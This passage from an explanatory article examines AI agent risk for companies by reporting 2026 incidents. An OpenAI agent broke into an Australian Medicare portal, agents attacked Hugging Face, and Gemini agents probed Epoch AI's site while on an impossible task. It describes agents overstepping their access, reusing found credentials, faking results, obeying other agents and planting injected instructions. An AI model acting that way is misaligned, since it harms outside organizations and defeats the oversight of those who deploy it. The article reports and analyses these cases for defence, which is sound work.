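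The agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. This is indirect prompt injection with an AI agent as the attacker. A business agent could in principle receive hostile text written by another AI agent rather than by a criminal.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is closer to business use because it began with an ordinary research task. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and messages that the Australian government released on November 23.

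On June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records or taken credentials. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

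OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10. That was 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials didn't know for another nine days.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

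### Findings since October

More cases have emerged as the laboratories search their records. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the Hugging Face attack remains the most severe case OpenAI has found. Information Age reports that the computing for this review costs more than $500,000 a day.

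In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and its count of incidents isn't comparable with OpenAI's count of organizations. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its internal models and systems.

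In another case, the safety testing company Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon would handle an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article based on BleepingComputer's reporting, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organization behind the real problems, on October 20. They were looking for administrators' credentials and private test records.

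Epoch AI opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff, and set up a test address to observe them. In three hours, Epoch AI recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to that address. It couldn't confirm which model the agents used, so the identification of Gemini depends on Trajectory Labs. If that identification is right, the case shows that resisting hostile text and using proper means to complete a task are separate kinds of safety. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon had one of the lowest success rates in Gray Swan's comparison, but the model still used improper means to pursue an impossible task.

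### How the conditions differ

The table compares ordinary business agents with the July security tests and the Medicare agent. The first column draws on the surveys and cases described earlier.

| | Ordinary business agent | OpenAI, Anthropic and UK security tests | OpenAI's Medicare agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Usually short and routine, such as six tool calls per invoice | Hard and sometimes impossible, with some work lasting days | Open-ended research |
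| Number of agents | Often one, sometimes a small team | One per run by design, but about 1,200 shared a message board at OpenAI | One reported |
| Safeguards | The model provider's normal ones, plus the company's own | Filters against hacking off, or product safeguards missing | Usual safeguards missing |
| Access | Company data through a few chosen tools | Software for running code, plus internet access by design, by mistake or through flaws | The internet |
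| Supervision | Often a person within ten steps | Mostly after the event | Discovered in a later review |
| Source of the fault | Hostile text, a compromised tool or a missing limit | Pursuit of the task, combined with weak isolation or open access | Pursuit of the task, combined with a weak portal |
| Who is harmed first | The company, its customers and its suppliers | Outside organizations and people | A government agency |
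| Size of loss | Up to about $50,000 in the runaway loops described, and unknown for most data thefts | Stolen credentials and data, with no dollar total | No known loss of patient data |

The frequency of these incidents is even harder to compare than their cost. The institute found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of its runs, nearly 2,000 times the share in which Anthropic found a breach. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted any serious step outside the task, including failed attempts. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a much larger and more varied set of tests. Neither figure estimates the risk for a payables agent, whose job doesn't involve attacking anything.

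### Misdirected agents and persistent agents

In most of the business failures described so far, someone or something misdirects the agent, or its owner fails to limit it. If the wholesaler removed the hidden text from an invoice, its payables agent would go back to matching orders. In the Medicare case, the agent broke into the portal to continue a legitimate task, without any hostile text prompting it.

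This difference affects which protections work. An injection detector would have found nothing in the Medicare case. CaMeL, the design that keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work, might not help either. If the planning model itself wrote a forbidden step into its program, only the company's rules could stop it.

The contrast is weaker in the Hugging Face case, where agents also misdirected one another. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Text from a source with no authority changed what an agent did, much as a hostile email might. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the attack. Some agents refused to take part, so the messages didn't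 sway every agent that read them.

Anthropic's cases combine both kinds of failure. The false statement about internet access misled the models, and the open connection left them without a limit everyone thought was in place. Opus 4.7 kept pursuing its goal after the misunderstanding had cleared up.

Ordinary agents can also persist like the agents in the experiments, as the payables agent does when it keeps repeating a failed order lookup. An agent that can run commands and search for passwords might try to get the order another way. The same failed lookup could therefore lead to a large bill or a break-in, depending partly on the agent's access.

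Milder examples have already occurred in normal work. As described earlier, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an approved upload failed. At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the company's data during a routine task, with no attacker involved. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That collection mixes experiments with other use, so it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in companies.

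### Whether the laboratory cases matter to companies

Business Standard's reporters Das and Aryan found that companies are more immediately concerned about unpredictable software with access to critical operations than about an agent that develops its own agenda. They quote Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who calls it a "really bad idea" to let systems automatically carry out plans written by a language model. He objects because the output is "unpredictable and non-normative", meaning roughly that no sense of right and wrong guides it, though he doesn't think the systems are malicious.

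In the article, Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, concludes from this that most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI prefers several specialized agents to one with access to everything, so that a wrong decision does less damage. For the wholesaler, a wrong payment is a much more pressing concern than its agent hacking a bank.

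Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security company Embroidery, thinks the laboratory cases are closer to ordinary business than that. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, he asks whether a company would notice if a developer gave OpenAI's coding agent a long task, walked away, and it started hacking Hugging Face. He considers the risk low in a back-and-forth chat but says it rises "dramatically" when an agent has a long, difficult task and nobody is watching. He adds that OpenAI had all the logs and still missed the attack.

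Korman sells protection against this problem and gives no measurements. But OpenAI's findings support his view of task difficulty and length, because agents with large reasoning budgets working on unsolved tasks did most of the damage. Newport's explanation fits a wrong invoice total better than it fits the Hugging Face attack. Individual outputs may be unpredictable, but random error alone does not explain why hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same result.

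Both views can be right because they mostly concern different agents. Most deployed agents have narrow jobs, and the institute says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly said that the first two disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The later cases add to that evidence, though they also come from experiments.

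### How much the missing safeguards explain

Companies normally buy models with safeguards that the experiments lacked. OpenAI later tested a model on ExploitGym with and without the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Adding them could reduce how often the model compromised infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents.

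These are the developers' own claims, and even a hundredfold reduction may leave some risk. If an agent compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would lower that to 0.1%. A company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model may not get the same benefit, because it writes its own instructions and supplies its own software.

The experiments still provide some evidence about commercial products, because businesses can buy Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face attack as a whole is weaker evidence, since the main model was never for sale. The institute also stresses that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available.

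Basic security mistakes mattered in the laboratories as much as they do in companies. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and Anthropic's agents exploited weak passwords. In the second LiteLLM compromise, a human attacker got in with a key from a public repository. A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that instructions can't compensate for weak infrastructure. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the instructions described a closed network, but the network was open.

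Many companies would struggle to contain such an agent. In the survey by HFS Research and Infosys, only 16% of companies said their security infrastructure could readily handle threats specific to agents.

A company can also become a target without using agents itself. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. An agent looking for price data could probe the wholesaler's supplier website in the same way, and the defence would be the same as against a human intruder.

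### When a business agent becomes more like an experimental one

Suppose the purchase-order server fails on a Friday evening. One of the wholesaler's programmers gives a coding agent access to the company's computers and the internet, tells it not to stop until the lookups work, and goes home. The fault is on the outside firm's side, so nothing the agent is allowed to do can fix it. During the night, it finds an old password for the outside firm's systems in a configuration file.

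The agent now has an impossible task, plenty of time and a password for the supplier's systems, although nobody has injected any text or altered a tool. It might report the fault and stop, as it should. If it used the password, the wholesaler would have to explain the intrusion.

Several changes would move a business agent in this direction:

- **The task may be impossible, and the agent has no acceptable way to stop.** Orders not to give up make this worse. The evidence for this condition is strongest, because it played a part at OpenAI, in some of the institute's runs and in the Trajectory Labs experiment.
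- **The agent works for hours without a person checking it.** A large budget gives it time to try methods that a short run would never reach.
- **It can run code and reach the open internet.** The payables agent has neither ability, so a bad decision can only misuse its few tools.
- **It can find credentials beyond those its task needs.** Old configuration files and support messages often contain them.
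- **Separate agents can leave messages for one another.** A shared folder or ticket queue could serve this purpose without anyone intending it.
- **The company removes the provider's safeguards or replaces the surrounding software.** Earlier test results may then no longer apply.

These conditions reinforce one another. A hard task is fairly safe if the agent can only read a few files, and internet access matters less if the agent performs six fixed steps and stops. At the wholesaler, the weekend repair meets most of the conditions, while the payables work meets almost none. The same model can do both jobs, so companies should assess each task they give an agent.

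Letting an agent stop when it can't finish a task is probably the cheapest protection. OpenAI is now training its models to identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. The wholesaler can similarly treat "no matching order found" as a completed job and pass the invoice to the clerk. For the weekend repair, the programmer could ask the agent to diagnose the server by Monday instead of fixing it, and withhold access to the outside firm's systems.
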